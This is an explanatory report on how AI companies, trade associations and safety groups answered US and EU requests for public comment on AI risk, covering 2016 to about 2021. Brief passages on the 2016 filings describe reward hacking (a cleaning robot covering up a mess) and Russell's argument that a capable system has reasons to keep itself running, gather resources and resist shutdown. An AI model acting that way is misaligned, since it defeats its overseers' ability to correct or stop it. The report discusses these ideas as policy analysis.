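# How Industry Positions on AI Risk Shifted Across a Decade of Public Comment Dockets, 2016 to 2026

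## What public comment dockets are and what they can show

A public comment docket is the file in which a US government agency keeps a notice asking for the public's views and the answers it receives. Anyone may answer, including private citizens, universities, companies, and trade associations, which file on behalf of their member companies. Most federal agencies post their dockets on Regulations.gov. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collects 40 dockets from ten agencies, counting only those that dealt closely with artificial intelligence and led to a government response such as a report or guidance. The European counterpart is the public consultation, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, runs while it prepares or reviews a law.

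Companies that build AI models have answered government requests for public comment since 2016. Each answer gives the company's name and the date, so an outsider can compare what a company told the government about AI risk in one year with what it said several years later. The value of that comparison depends on who asks, what a filer stands to gain or lose, and what the agency must do with the answer.

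### Requests for information

A request for information (RFI) is a published invitation to answer questions. The US health department, HHS, says in its guide to regulation that agencies generally use RFIs to ask how they should carry out a law, whether they should write a new rule, or whether an old one needs changing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Congressional and Regulatory Correspondence* defines a request for comment (RFC) as a request for views on systems, programs and processes outside rulemaking. Neither creates a rule, though HHS says RFIs "sometimes lead to formal rulemaking".

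A request for information commits neither the agency nor respondents to much, as the White House's 2016 request shows. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on 27 June and accepted responses until 22 July. It listed eleven topics, ranging from law and governance to incentive prizes, with "the safety and control issues for AI" third. Answering was voluntary, and respondents could skip any topic. OSTP would not consider responses longer than 2,000 words. It warned that it might post responses online unchanged, so it asked people to leave out confidential business information. The notice contained no draft rule and no promise to reply.

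### Comments on a proposed rule

Rulemaking is different because it can end in a regulation that binds people. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants a new regulation normally has to publish a proposal first and invite comment. According to *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), by the Office of the Federal Register, the comment period usually lasts 30 to 60 days but can last 180 days or more for complex rules. The agency must base its conclusions on the comments, data and expert opinion it has gathered in the record, not on the number of supporters and opponents. When it issues the final rule, it must respond to the major criticisms and explain why it didn't choose the alternatives.

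Courts enforce that duty. A Federal Register notice (2021) quotes the Supreme Court's 2015 statement that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". *Inside the Federal Rulemaking Process* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2021) explains that a court can make an agency start again if it fails to do its legal work.

An agency can reply to a comment without acting on it. Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will hold up in court.

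Companies probably write differently when commenting on a proposed rule than when answering an RFI. A proposed rule gives them specific text to respond to, and they have reason to dispute individual clauses because a judge may later read the exchange. An RFI has no such text, so they can describe the policy they would like and endorse broad principles with little risk. A company that supports "testing" in reply to an RFI and then objects to a particular testing rule has not necessarily changed its position.

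An advance notice of proposed rulemaking falls between a request for information (RFI) and a notice of proposed rulemaking. As with an RFI, the agency asks questions before drafting anything, but it is already considering a regulation.

### European consultations

The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023), a handbook for its own staff, distinguishes "feedback," which means general views on a document with no set questions, from "consultation," which means structured input on specific questions or background papers. Americans would call either one "comments." An initiative that needs a formal impact assessment normally requires a 12-week public consultation, while a document published only for feedback usually stays open for four weeks.

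The consultation is an online questionnaire of at most ten pages, with questions for citizens and, where relevant, harder ones for specialists. Respondents may also attach a position paper. Multiple-choice answers are easy to tabulate across filers because everyone chose from the same options, but the Commission wrote those options. The position papers, which companies write in their own words, are the closest equivalent to American comments.

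The Commission publishes the contributions, and its rules call for a factual summary within eight weeks of closing, though it treats this deadline as indicative when there are many responses. It does not have to reply to individual filers, but it must write a "synopsis report" explaining how, and how far, it took their views into account. An article in Euronews (2026) called for shorter and more readable synopses, and for summaries of the stakeholder meetings and targeted consultations that take place outside the public portal. The European Court of Auditors' *'Have your say!'* (2019) concluded that the consultations engage citizens but are not publicized well enough.

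When a US agency finishes a rulemaking, it has made the rule, whereas the European Commission only proposes laws. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then negotiate each proposal, so a company that dislikes the result of a consultation has further chances to change it.

### The dockets and their size

The table lists the main general requests for comment. The 2016 count comes from Felten and Lyons (2016), who were then officials at OSTP. NTIA (2023), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, counted the comments on its own request. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, reported the total for OSTP's 2023 request. The largest figure comes from NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* the Action Plan request. NITRD is the federal programme that coordinates computing research, and its office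 also posted the responses to the 2018 and later 2025 requests on research planning. The European figure comes from *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023).

| Date | Issuing body | Subject | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2016 | OSTP | The future of AI, including safety and control | 161 |
| September–October 2018 | NITRD's coordination office | Update of the federal AI research plan | — |
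| 2020 | European Commission | Plans for regulating AI in Europe | 1,216 |
| April–June 2023 | NTIA | AI accountability: audits, assessments, certification | about 1,447 |
| May–July 2023 | OSTP | National AI strategy | 491 |
| February–March 2025 | OSTP, with NITRD's office and the National Science Foundation | AI Action Plan | 10,068 |
| 2025 | NITRD's coordination office | Rewriting the federal AI research plan | 333 |

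Other consultations are narrower. Those in the United States cover draft federal guidance, open weights (model parameters that anyone can download), government purchasing, and reporting rules. Those in Europe cover liability and general-purpose models.

The comment totals in the last column are very weak evidence about industry, because a docket's comments can come mostly from individuals. This limits what can be concluded from the Action Plan request drawing more than 60 times as many responses as the 2016 one. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), NTIA's report on its own docket, attributes about 1,250 of the comments to individuals and about 175 to organisations or people writing in an institutional capacity. Industry, including trade associations, made up 48% of the smaller group, which is around 84 filings, or about 6% of the docket.

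Many comments are also very short, and some are copies. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and set aside 10,452 because they were less than two pages long. After removing duplicates and unusable files, they had 2,664 left to analyse. They reproduce two near-identical letters, one from a "skilled artist" in animation and one from the owner of a small animation business, that share whole paragraphs about AI companies and copyright. NITRD removed duplicates from the Action Plan comments before publishing them, so their total is not directly comparable with totals that include duplicates.

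### Three themes

*Catastrophic risk* here means the risk of mass casualties, comparable large-scale damage, or loss of human control over AI. The best-known public expression of this concern is a 2023 statement, signed by leading AI scientists and executives, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*). The definition excludes biased hiring software, lost privacy and copyright disputes. Those harms are real and fill many pages of the dockets, but a company can discuss them without taking a position on catastrophic risk. The same is true of "safety", which may refer to something like the safe operation of a delivery robot.

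An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, whether its developer or an outsider runs it. It is easy to confuse with an audit or licensing. An audit, usually by an independent party, examines a system or a company against stated criteria. Licensing requires a developer to get the government's permission before building or releasing a model. A licensing scheme would almost certainly rely on evaluations, but many people favour evaluations and oppose licences.

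*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm. It may require proof of fault, or it may apply regardless of fault, which is called strict liability. In AI, people often argue about whether the developer that built the model or the deployer, the company or agency that put it to use, should pay.

The themes are related. NTIA describes disclosure about AI systems as an "accountability input" whose effect depends on factors including regulation, liability law and what customers can do with the information. By the same reasoning, a commenter may call for extensive testing in a filing without addressing what happens to a company whose tested model still causes harm.

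### Four questions for each filing

Company filings are long and courteous, and most of them support responsible AI. Checking every filing for the same four things helps identify the filer's specific position: which harm the filer names, who the filer thinks should act, what instrument they should use (such as a standard, an audit, a licence or a lawsuit), and whether that instrument is voluntary or binding.

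A hypothetical comment might say, "Congress should encourage developers of frontier models to test them for biological-weapons risks before release, using standards from NIST." Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, and NIST is the federal standards agency. The comment addresses a catastrophic harm, which is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Congress would encourage the testing, NIST would write the standards, and developers would run the tests. The proposed instrument is an evaluation before release, and the verb "encourage" makes it voluntary.

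If "encourage" were changed to "require", the harm, the actors and the test would stay the same, but the company would be asking for a law. A reader who had noted only "supports pre-release testing" would miss this difference, which is the most important one between the two versions. If independent examiners had to do the testing instead of developers, the company would be asking for something close to an audit. The company doesn't mention liability in any of these versions, so its position on liability should be recorded as "silent" rather than "opposed".

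Carvão and colleagues argue that every framework for analysing policy builds in value choices, and that these should be made visible and open to challenge. The scheme used here to read filings favours concrete requests and very large harms. A thoughtful filing about discrimination in lending would have almost nothing recorded under the first theme, but that would not reflect on its quality.

### What the evidence can bear

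Filing is voluntary, so a company with an awkward position can stay away, and a docket records the views of those who saw an advantage in speaking. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied considerably with outreach and consultation design. In Australia, individuals made up 36% of respondents and firms about 24%. Tallberg and colleagues treat consultation answers as a good source on what organisations want from regulation, but recognise the risk of bias from who takes part. In the European consultation, 460 of the 1,216 contributions did not identify the stakeholder behind them.

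The agency also picks the questions. In 2016 OSTP asked about safety and control in general terms. In 2023 NTIA asked 34 questions, including some on audits and licensing. In 2025 the government wanted a plan that would keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. A company that wrote about audits in 2023 and regulatory burdens in 2025 was at least partly answering what it had been asked.

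Length limits make it harder to tell why a filing omits a topic. A filer limited to 2,000 words and interested in research funding and immigration may have had no room to discuss catastrophic risk. For the 2018 request, NITRD's *Federal Register Notice* (2018) set a ten-page limit and requested a single submission from each institution. Longer filings can cover more topics, so a topic that first appears in a 40-page submission may not be a new concern for the filer.

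A company's comment is primarily advocacy. The company knows that competitors, journalists and regulators may read it, and lawyers have probably reviewed it. The comment shows what the company was willing to request publicly under its own name, but not what its executives believe. Companies also advocate through lobbying, press work and testimony to Congress.

Company filings usually cite little evidence. Tran and colleagues found that comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. The researchers suggest a division of labour, in which firms argue informally and their associations provide the legal support. An association's filing is therefore a poor substitute for the view of any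 one member. The researchers could not test whether comments changed policy, because many of the requests for comment never led to a regulation.

Comparing the same filers over time is better evidence of a change in position than comparing totals. Suppose ten developers answer one request and six of them favour mandatory testing. Three years later the same ten repeat their views, and thirty new filers oppose it. Support among filers has dropped from 60% to 15%, although nobody has changed position.

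Tracking the same filer over time takes some care. Tran and colleagues had to match names such as Google LLC and Google Inc., and trace subsidiaries such as DeepMind to their parents, before they could tell who had filed more than once. A company also changes over ten years. It may have new products and rivals, and it may want to please a new administration. The best evidence of a shift is a company that answers a similar question twice, with enough space both times, and drops or reverses a specific request. Some important filers have only a short record. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has no answer from 2016, so comparisons across the whole decade have to rely on older companies and trade associations.

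## 2016: developers answer the White House's first questions about AI

In 2016, each AI program did only a narrow range of tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had just beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go, and other programs translated text, labelled photographs or helped to drive cars. So when OSTP asked about "safety and control issues" that June, a company could reasonably write about products such as self-driving cars or about future machines that surpass people at most things, and respondents covered both.

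The White House (2016) released the responses in September as one long, apparently unedited file, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One entry reads, in full, "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's. The same text from Columbus Research, a small AI firm in San Diego, appears twice and counts as two of the 161 responses.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Toyota and two trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the US Chamber of Commerce, filed comments. IBM sent only a link to a 2,000-word essay on its website, so the file contains none of IBM's arguments. Anyone relying on the file alone would wrongly conclude that IBM had offered no views.

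### Google, Microsoft and the trade associations

In its response, number 145 in the OSTP file, Google described AI as "a practical software engineering tool" that already ran its spam filters, photo search and translation. It considered many discussions of both the benefits and consequences of machine learning "speculative", because they dwelt on long-term implications and "theoretical edge cases". Google thought researchers had many questions to answer before society would have to face such hypotheticals. Its more immediate priorities were keeping research open, working on tangible problems, and bringing a wider range of people into the field. The harm it described most concretely was biased decisions, with an example from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software used by courts.

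Google asked for "a cautious and nuanced regulatory approach". In its view, if safety required new rules, agencies that already knew a sector should take the lead on particular uses of AI there, while industry best practices and self-regulatory bodies would cover much of what remained. Google did not oppose all regulation in 2016, but it preferred rules for specific uses of AI, such as in medicine or driving, to rules for AI in general.

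Microsoft wrote much more about how systems fail. Its response drew on a talk by Eric Horvitz, a managing director at Microsoft Research, at the White House's workshop on safety and control. Horvitz argued that engineers cannot model every way a system might go wrong. They know about some of the gaps in their models but not others, and a fail-safe system has to cope with both the known gaps and what Horvitz called "unknown unknowns". Microsoft suggested several approaches for researchers to develop. A system could choose a lower-risk action even if that meant giving up some benefit. It could monitor its own performance and alert a person when something looked abnormal. It could also run several different models on the same problem, so that it didn't depend on a single model and its gaps.

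Microsoft gave the modest example of a car that notices a dangerous stretch of road ahead and prompts an inattentive driver. It did not say that the same techniques might matter for far more capable systems. Microsoft listed lost jobs, biased data and AI that puts "great power in the hands of a few" among its worries, but did not mention catastrophic risk.

CCIA's numbered answers cover topics 1, 2, 4 and 8, but not topic 3, which was safety and control. It mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, only to say that AGI was a staple of science fiction and not the subject of current research. It wanted the government to convene existing agencies before considering new rules. If new rules proved necessary, it preferred guidelines based on principles. It also opposed requiring human involvement in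 every AI system, arguing that people are often biased themselves.

Much of this matches Google's filing. Both contrast AI as a tool with AI in science fiction, both rely on expert agencies and self-regulation, and both recommend that the United States promote flexible copyright law abroad. The two filings probably don't represent independent opinions.

The US Chamber of Commerce was blunter, writing that fears of "rogue AI" rest on the idea that machines can become sentient, which it called a misunderstanding of AI. It thought scrutiny should focus on how people might use AI harmfully, by mistake or out of malice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to control advanced AI, included part of the Chamber's answer in its selection of responses, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

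### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

When Google turned to safety, it pointed to a paper that its researchers and others had posted that same June, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who led the work at Google's research group Google Brain, later co-founded Anthropic. X, the Google offshoot once called Google X, filed separately and endorsed the paper's five problems as the right ones for innovators to keep in mind:

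- **Negative side effects:** a system disturbs its surroundings while pursuing its goal.
- **Reward hacking:** a system earns its reward without doing the job, like a cleaning robot that covers up a mess.
- **Scalable oversight:** people cannot supervise everything a system does.
- **Safe exploration:** a system that learns by trying things may try something dangerous.
- **Distributional shift:** a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on.

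All five problems apply to a household robot, and none requires a machine smarter than its owner. That made the paper easy for a company to cite. Google cited it as an example of rigorous engineering research that gives the builders of AI systems tools. MIRI recommended the paper because it expected the same problems to arise later in more advanced systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with humanity's long-term future, listed it among research agendas that deserved more money.

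The agreement was weaker than the shared citation suggests. X explained scalable oversight as building systems "independent enough not to need constant supervision", which is a product feature. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, described it as making sure an algorithm still behaves as intended when human feedback becomes rare or stops. A robot vacuum that runs without supervision would meet X's description, but it would meet the Institute's only if it also kept doing what its owner wanted.

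OpenAI, then a non-profit less than a year old, took a position between Google's and MIRI's. In the passage that MIRI reproduced, the OpenAI researcher Ian Goodfellow wrote that "over the very long term" it would be important to build systems that understand their users' values and are aligned with them. He wanted public funding for this research so that the field could start before serious problems occurred. Google had also asked for public research funding, but for new applications and for the technology's "potential limits and shortfalls", and it wanted to deal with nearer problems before distant ones.

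### The argument for starting early

The Chamber's point about sentience did not address the concern MIRI raised in its main response, number 136 in the OSTP file. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that the long-term worry was that a machine would pursue its assigned goal too well, which had little to do with Hollywood machines that wake up and rebel.

Soares quoted an argument by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook. If *n* variables describe the outcome of a system's actions, but the objective that people give the system depends on only *k* of them, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values because its objective doesn't penalize extreme values.

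A delivery system's results might be described with three numbers: delivery time, fuel used and parcels broken. Its designers tell it to minimise delivery time only, so *n* is 3 and *k* is 1. If driving fast over potholes saves one second per trip, the system will do it, however many parcels break. The designers would notice and fix this quickly. Russell was concerned about a system so capable that fixing it is hard, partly because such a system has a reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources, since both help it finish almost any task.

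MIRI proposed three kinds of research in response. The first would help designers specify what they actually want, and the second would make systems pursue a given objective reliably. The third would limit the damage when the first two fail, for example by designing objectives that give a system no incentive to prevent (or cause) its own shutdown. MIRI conceded that experts disagreed widely about how long advanced AI would take, but it thought this uncertainty was a reason to begin the research, since some of the useful work was already possible.

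FLI filed two versions of its response, numbers 132 and 149, both marked "revised". In the second, FLI wrote more explicitly that safety becomes a question "of existential importance" if AI comes to exceed most or all human mental abilities. Both versions recommend that at least 5% of AI funding go to robustness, interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its outputs), alignment with human values, and safety. In another response, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote that about 10,000 scientists were working on intelligent machines, but only about 1% of them worked on making the machines safe, with an even smaller share of the funding.

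The best reply came from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which builds and tests autonomous systems. Its researchers agreed that AI would produce unintended behaviour, but argued that the damage would stay within the system's task. A self-driving car, for example, cannot reason about the global political order, because its designers have no incentive to give it that ability. They concluded that failures would be "limited, controllable, and repairable".

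Unlike the remark about sentience, this is a real argument, and it fitted the AI of 2016 well. But it depends on AI systems remaining what the laboratory called "dedicated specialists", which it expected for the foreseeable future. That premise failed with the arrival of general-purpose models, because a developer that sells one model for thousands of tasks has a strong incentive to widen what the model can do. The most careful reason given in 2016 for setting the danger aside therefore no longer holds, though this doesn't prove that MIRI was right about the danger.

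Some industry respondents were more worried than the AI developers. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", but wanted nothing to impede narrower AI. Beltran also feared that software copies of human brains would let the richest and most powerful people multiply their influence.

### Attention and money before rules

In 2016 MIRI was among the organisations most worried about catastrophe, but it recommended "against broad regulatory interventions" because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and the technology could save lives and solve social problems in the near term. MIRI wanted policymakers to give developers incentives to cooperate, because developers who fear losing a race will cut corners on safety. FLI made the same point about races in nearly the same words.

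FLI did want one kind of binding rule, an international agreement against offensive weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Human Rights Watch also supported a ban in its filing. But these proposals concerned the use of AI in war, and neither MIRI nor FLI asked the government to require developers to test their models or get government permission to build them.

Legal scholars had already proposed such ideas, including an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, a Federal Robotics Commission and an "FDA for algorithms", named after the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Some of these proposals would have required developers to submit their technology for certification. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, cited them and devoted its response to arguing against them. It said that regulators who try to prevent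 hypothetical problems will often guess wrong and block useful experiments. It favoured "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies by default unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. The companies' silence on licensing in 2016 therefore can't be explained by a lack of proposals, although these appeared mostly in law journals and no bill or agency supported them.

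Attitudes to long-term risk did not predict attitudes to regulation. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional society, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Yet it also suggested that government consider whether some settings, such as high-speed financial trading, need limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions so that people can keep control. On this point, the association was more willing than MIRI to consider a restriction.

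Columbus Research worried that someone experimenting with AI on rented computers could accidentally release a program that overloaded networks or attacked its host. "Who would know?" it asked. It offered three possible remedies: monitoring internet traffic for suspicious patterns, having cloud companies police themselves voluntarily, and registering certain kinds of AI developers so that the government could oversee them. Registration is weaker than licensing because it need not involve approval, but neither Google nor Microsoft proposed anything like it.

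Respondents disagreed about whether officials should talk about long-term risk at all. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted them to avoid alarming language when no risk could be quantified. Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, which also filed, told FedScoop that "destigmatizing" AI was the most important thing the government could do. MIRI and FLI wanted officials to treat the risk as a serious research subject. The disagreement was over attention and some research money, so settling it required fairly little.

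### Testing and who pays for harm

The table compares eight responses in the OSTP file on evaluation and liability.

| Filer | Evaluation | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Research into staged testing, like drug trials; disclosure of failure rates | Silent, apart from a mention of "redress" |
| Google | Better tools for diagnosing biased results | Silent |
| CCIA | Tools to diagnose failures that cause discrimination | Existing law already offers remedies for discrimination |
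| Toyota | Simulation, because road tests cover too few miles | Unclear which legal standard would apply |
| MIRI | Research on analysing and verifying systems | Silent |
| FLI | Research on verification; worst-case analysis | Silent |
| MITRE | Assurance cases and hazard analysis | Silent |
| Johns Hopkins laboratory | Mathematical proof of safe behaviour | Perhaps strict liability |

Microsoft mentioned drug trials as a model for testing AI. A new medicine goes through several phases of testing on people, and the company then needs the FDA's approval to sell it. Microsoft adopted the idea of phased testing but not the approval requirement. It listed "phases of study, testing and reporting" for new capabilities in safety-critical fields among topics on which researchers should develop best practices. This was not early support for mandatory testing, since Microsoft did not say who would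 run the tests, whether anyone could refuse to take part, or what would happen to a system that failed.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, made a more developed proposal, asking researchers to adapt the assurance case, a method used in fields such as aviation, to AI. A developer first states exactly what a system will do, for example that a car will stop for a pedestrian at night. It then presents evidence and explains why it is enough to support the claim, so that an independent assessor can check the reasoning. The developer can build the system however it likes, provided the case for its safety is sound. MITRE complained that AI researchers showed little knowledge of methods that safety engineers had used for years.

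The Johns Hopkins laboratory tried to go beyond testing, because no set of trials can cover every situation a learning system might meet. Its researchers proved mathematical statements about which actions are safe, then searched for cases in which a system violated them. They had applied this method to ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose tables of responses cover more than a million states, and found risky scenarios that they said ordinary simulation would have missed. However, ACAS X does not learn while in use, so the work did not solve the harder problem of verifying systems that do.

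In a separate response, Andrew Critch of MIRI said he thought machine learning researchers needed more of the habits of computer security teams, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. But Critch warned against relying on trial and error with a superintelligent machine, because the machine might be dangerous during the test. He thought researchers would need a theory of how it would behave before they switched it on.

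Toyota was the only company in the table to quantify the testing problem. It had about 100 million vehicles on the road, each driven roughly 10,000 miles a year, or a trillion miles altogether. If 1% of that driving is difficult, an automated system would face 10 billion difficult miles every year. A million miles of road tests is one millionth of the annual total, so Toyota was relying heavily on simulation.

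Toyota was also the most direct of the companies about liability. When a human driver causes a crash, a court asks whether a reasonable person would have driven that way. Toyota did not know whether courts would judge an AI system and its developers by that test or by a stricter one, such as strict liability. It took no position on which was better, but argued that an individual harm should not necessarily outweigh the lives the same technology saves. It was firmer than Google on regulation, calling new frameworks "premature" and arguing that industry should develop any standards that proved necessary.

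The Johns Hopkins laboratory explained that the legal question is hard because a manufacturer can avoid a finding of negligence by warning customers about foreseeable risks, but this approach fails if an AI system behaves in ways its makers could not foresee. Strict liability would avoid this problem, although the laboratory thought it would still leave compensation unresolved.

Toyota addressed liability, while Google and Microsoft left it out. This may be because people already sued carmakers over crashes but rarely sued over a bad translation or a mislabelled photograph. Lack of room is a less likely explanation, since Toyota had the same 2,000-word limit.

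### What the White House took up

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. The report drew on five public workshops as well as the written responses. Its advice on regulation was close to what Google and CCIA had requested. It recommended that where existing rules already cover a risk, officials first consider whether those rules are adequate or need adapting to AI. If a new rule would raise costs or slow useful innovation, it advised them to look for ways to reduce the burden without making people less safe. The resemblance doesn't show that the companies persuaded anyone, because this was also an ordinary way for a US administration to approach a new technology.

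The Council's report also includes the safety engineers' concerns. It says AI developers had much to learn from the building of aircraft, bridges and power plants, including how to make a "safety case", which is much the same as MITRE's assurance case. According to MIRI, the report also discusses the open problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

The Council sided mostly with the sceptics on long-term risk. It considered machines "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years (by 2036). Its report also cites a survey of AI researchers in which half of the respondents put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because nearly all of that probability would have to fall between 2036 and 2040. The Council acknowledged that the survey's predictions were highly uncertain and gave more weight to what it called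 the consensus of private-sector experts.

It also asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. They suggested watching for systems that handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot able to do all the housework, for a single method that replaces several specialised ones, and for progress on particular technical obstacles. The obstacle they mentioned most was transfer learning, the ability to apply what a system has learned in one area to another.

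The Council concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the worries were justified: deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. MIRI called the outcome "very promising", which makes sense given that it had asked for research and advised against broad regulation. The Council's reasoning holds only if the precautions are cheap enough to be worth taking either way. Research funding clearly is, but a requirement to delay or withhold a profitable system would be much harder to justify to someone who thought the danger imaginary. Neither MIRI nor FLI had asked for such a requirement.

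## 2018 to 2021: principles, standards and the first federal guidance

The US government continued to consult the public about AI after 2016, including four consultations between 2018 and 2021 on the federal research plan, technical standards, the regulation of private uses of AI, and risk management. By then companies were selling AI for uses such as medicine, lending and hiring, and Google and Microsoft had published ethical principles for it. Company filings from these years deal mostly with biased decisions, privacy, security and systems that people cannot understand. As a remedy, companies most often recommended voluntary technical standards, which are agreed specifications or methods that they can choose to follow.

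### The four requests

NITRD's coordination office asked in the Federal Register whether the government should revise its 2016 plan for AI research. It accepted responses from 26 September to 26 October 2018. NITRD lists 46 responses, including ones from Microsoft, IBM, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Google is not on the list, and neither are MIRI and FLI, which had pressed hardest on long-term risk in 2016.

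In February 2019 a presidential order directed NIST to plan how federal agencies should take part in developing AI standards. NIST's request that May, also published in the Federal Register, listed 18 topics. They included the standards needed for "trustworthy" AI, with accuracy, transparency, security, privacy and robustness as examples, and whether the government was right to let the private sector lead on standards.

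The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the White House, published draft guidance in January 2020 on how agencies should regulate private uses of AI. After taking comments, it issued the final version that November as memo M-21-06. OMB told agencies to consider the effect on innovation before regulating, as well as alternatives such as pilot programmes and voluntary standards. It also warned them against holding AI to a standard so high that society would lose the benefits. The memo imposed no duties on companies, but it came closer to binding regulation than the other three exercises.

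In July, NIST (2021) asked for help with an AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that Congress had told it to write. It later extended the deadline to 15 September. This time its list of relevant characteristics included safety and harm from misuse, so companies had an obvious place to discuss very large harms.

### From safety to trustworthiness

Microsoft (2018) wrote mainly about trust, whereas in 2016 the company had written at length about systems that fail in ways their engineers cannot foresee. It proposed making "trustworthiness", which included safety and security, one of the foundations of the federal research plan. Its main worries were training data that reflect society's prejudices, systems whose reasoning people can't follow, and malicious use. It still wanted research on verifying how several adaptive systems behave when they interact, with room for people to intervene.

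Microsoft was also wary of simple demands for transparency. It reported experiments in which showing people a model's inner workings could overload them with information and keep them from noticing its mistakes. It therefore wanted researchers to ask who needs an explanation, and why, before choosing a method of explanation.

Much of the filing is about international competition. Microsoft listed what other governments were spending on AI, including €1.5 billion in France and $2 billion in South Korea, and warned that governments were increasingly seeking to regulate American businesses. It credited US success partly to a preference for "ex-post" regulation, which acts after harm occurs instead of requiring approval beforehand.

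The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a temporary body that advised Congress and the president, had a summary of the whole docket. NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020) does not include catastrophic risk among its nine prominent themes, which include biased data, better datasets, faster adoption and fewer government impediments. According to the summary, industry respondents wanted the last three, along with more cooperation with government.

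Google's 2019 filing, *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan*, shows the same narrowing. It names fairness, explainability, privacy and security as the four areas where AI needs particular thought. It treats safety under security, as a matter of making systems behave as intended "regardless of how attackers try to interfere". But most of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Google had cited in 2016, can arise without an attacker.

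Google still discussed those problems in *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, an undated white paper whose latest figures are from September 2018. In one example, a robot barista told to deliver coffee as fast as possible throws the cup. The white paper was a general policy statement rather than a reply to a request, so Google could choose its own headings. When Google answered NIST, it kept closer to the qualities NIST had listed.

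Companies also helped shape the official vocabulary. USCIB, a trade association for international business, told NIST that Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had worked in the expert group that developed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's 36 members and six other countries endorsed the principles in May 2019. Weeks later, Microsoft's *Developing Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019) urged NIST to recognise them in its work, and Google made a similar request in 2021. Similar language in company filings and government documents is therefore poor evidence of which side influenced the other.

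### What "evaluation" meant

In these filings, evaluating an AI system usually meant checking how well it did one job. Google recommended measuring error rates separately for different groups of people, building test sets from difficult cases, and asking diverse testers to try to make the system fail. It also advised developers to keep testing after launch.

The advice about groups matters because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose a lender's system assesses 1,000 applicants who would all repay a loan. It wrongly refuses 18 of the 900 applicants in one group (2%) and 20 of the 100 in another (20%). The overall error rate is 3.8%, so a developer who checked only that figure would probably approve the system.

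Microsoft went as far as recommending that researchers develop methods to set fairness criteria and confirm that a system meets them before anyone uses it. This was testing before release, a phrase that became common in AI policy five years later, but the test was for unfair treatment, and Microsoft did not ask for a law to require it.

All of these methods need a known task. A developer cannot calculate the rate of wrongful loan refusals for a model that might write poetry or computer code. The methods also test for incompetence or unfairness rather than for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at helping someone make a biological weapon, so a model could pass every test Google described and still be dangerous.

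Safety engineering could be thorough for a single application. Google described eight safeguards on the AI that controlled cooling in its data centres. For example, the system acted only when it had high confidence, and a second layer checked each action before it took effect. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system switched to a neutral state, and a person could override the AI at any time. This approach works well when engineers can define safe temperatures in advance.

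### Voluntary standards and riskier uses

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for large technology companies, expressed the standard industry view of regulation. It asked officials to consider existing policy tools first and to be cautious about adopting new laws, regulations or taxes (ITI, 2018). It argued that governments should limit mandatory requirements and prefer voluntary implementation and "self-attestation", in which a company declares that it meets a standard. It acknowledged that public safety might sometimes justify a mandatory rule.

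ITI did recommend one new law, a national privacy law, because it worried that other states would follow California and leave companies with conflicting requirements. Trade associations later used the same argument to oppose state AI laws.

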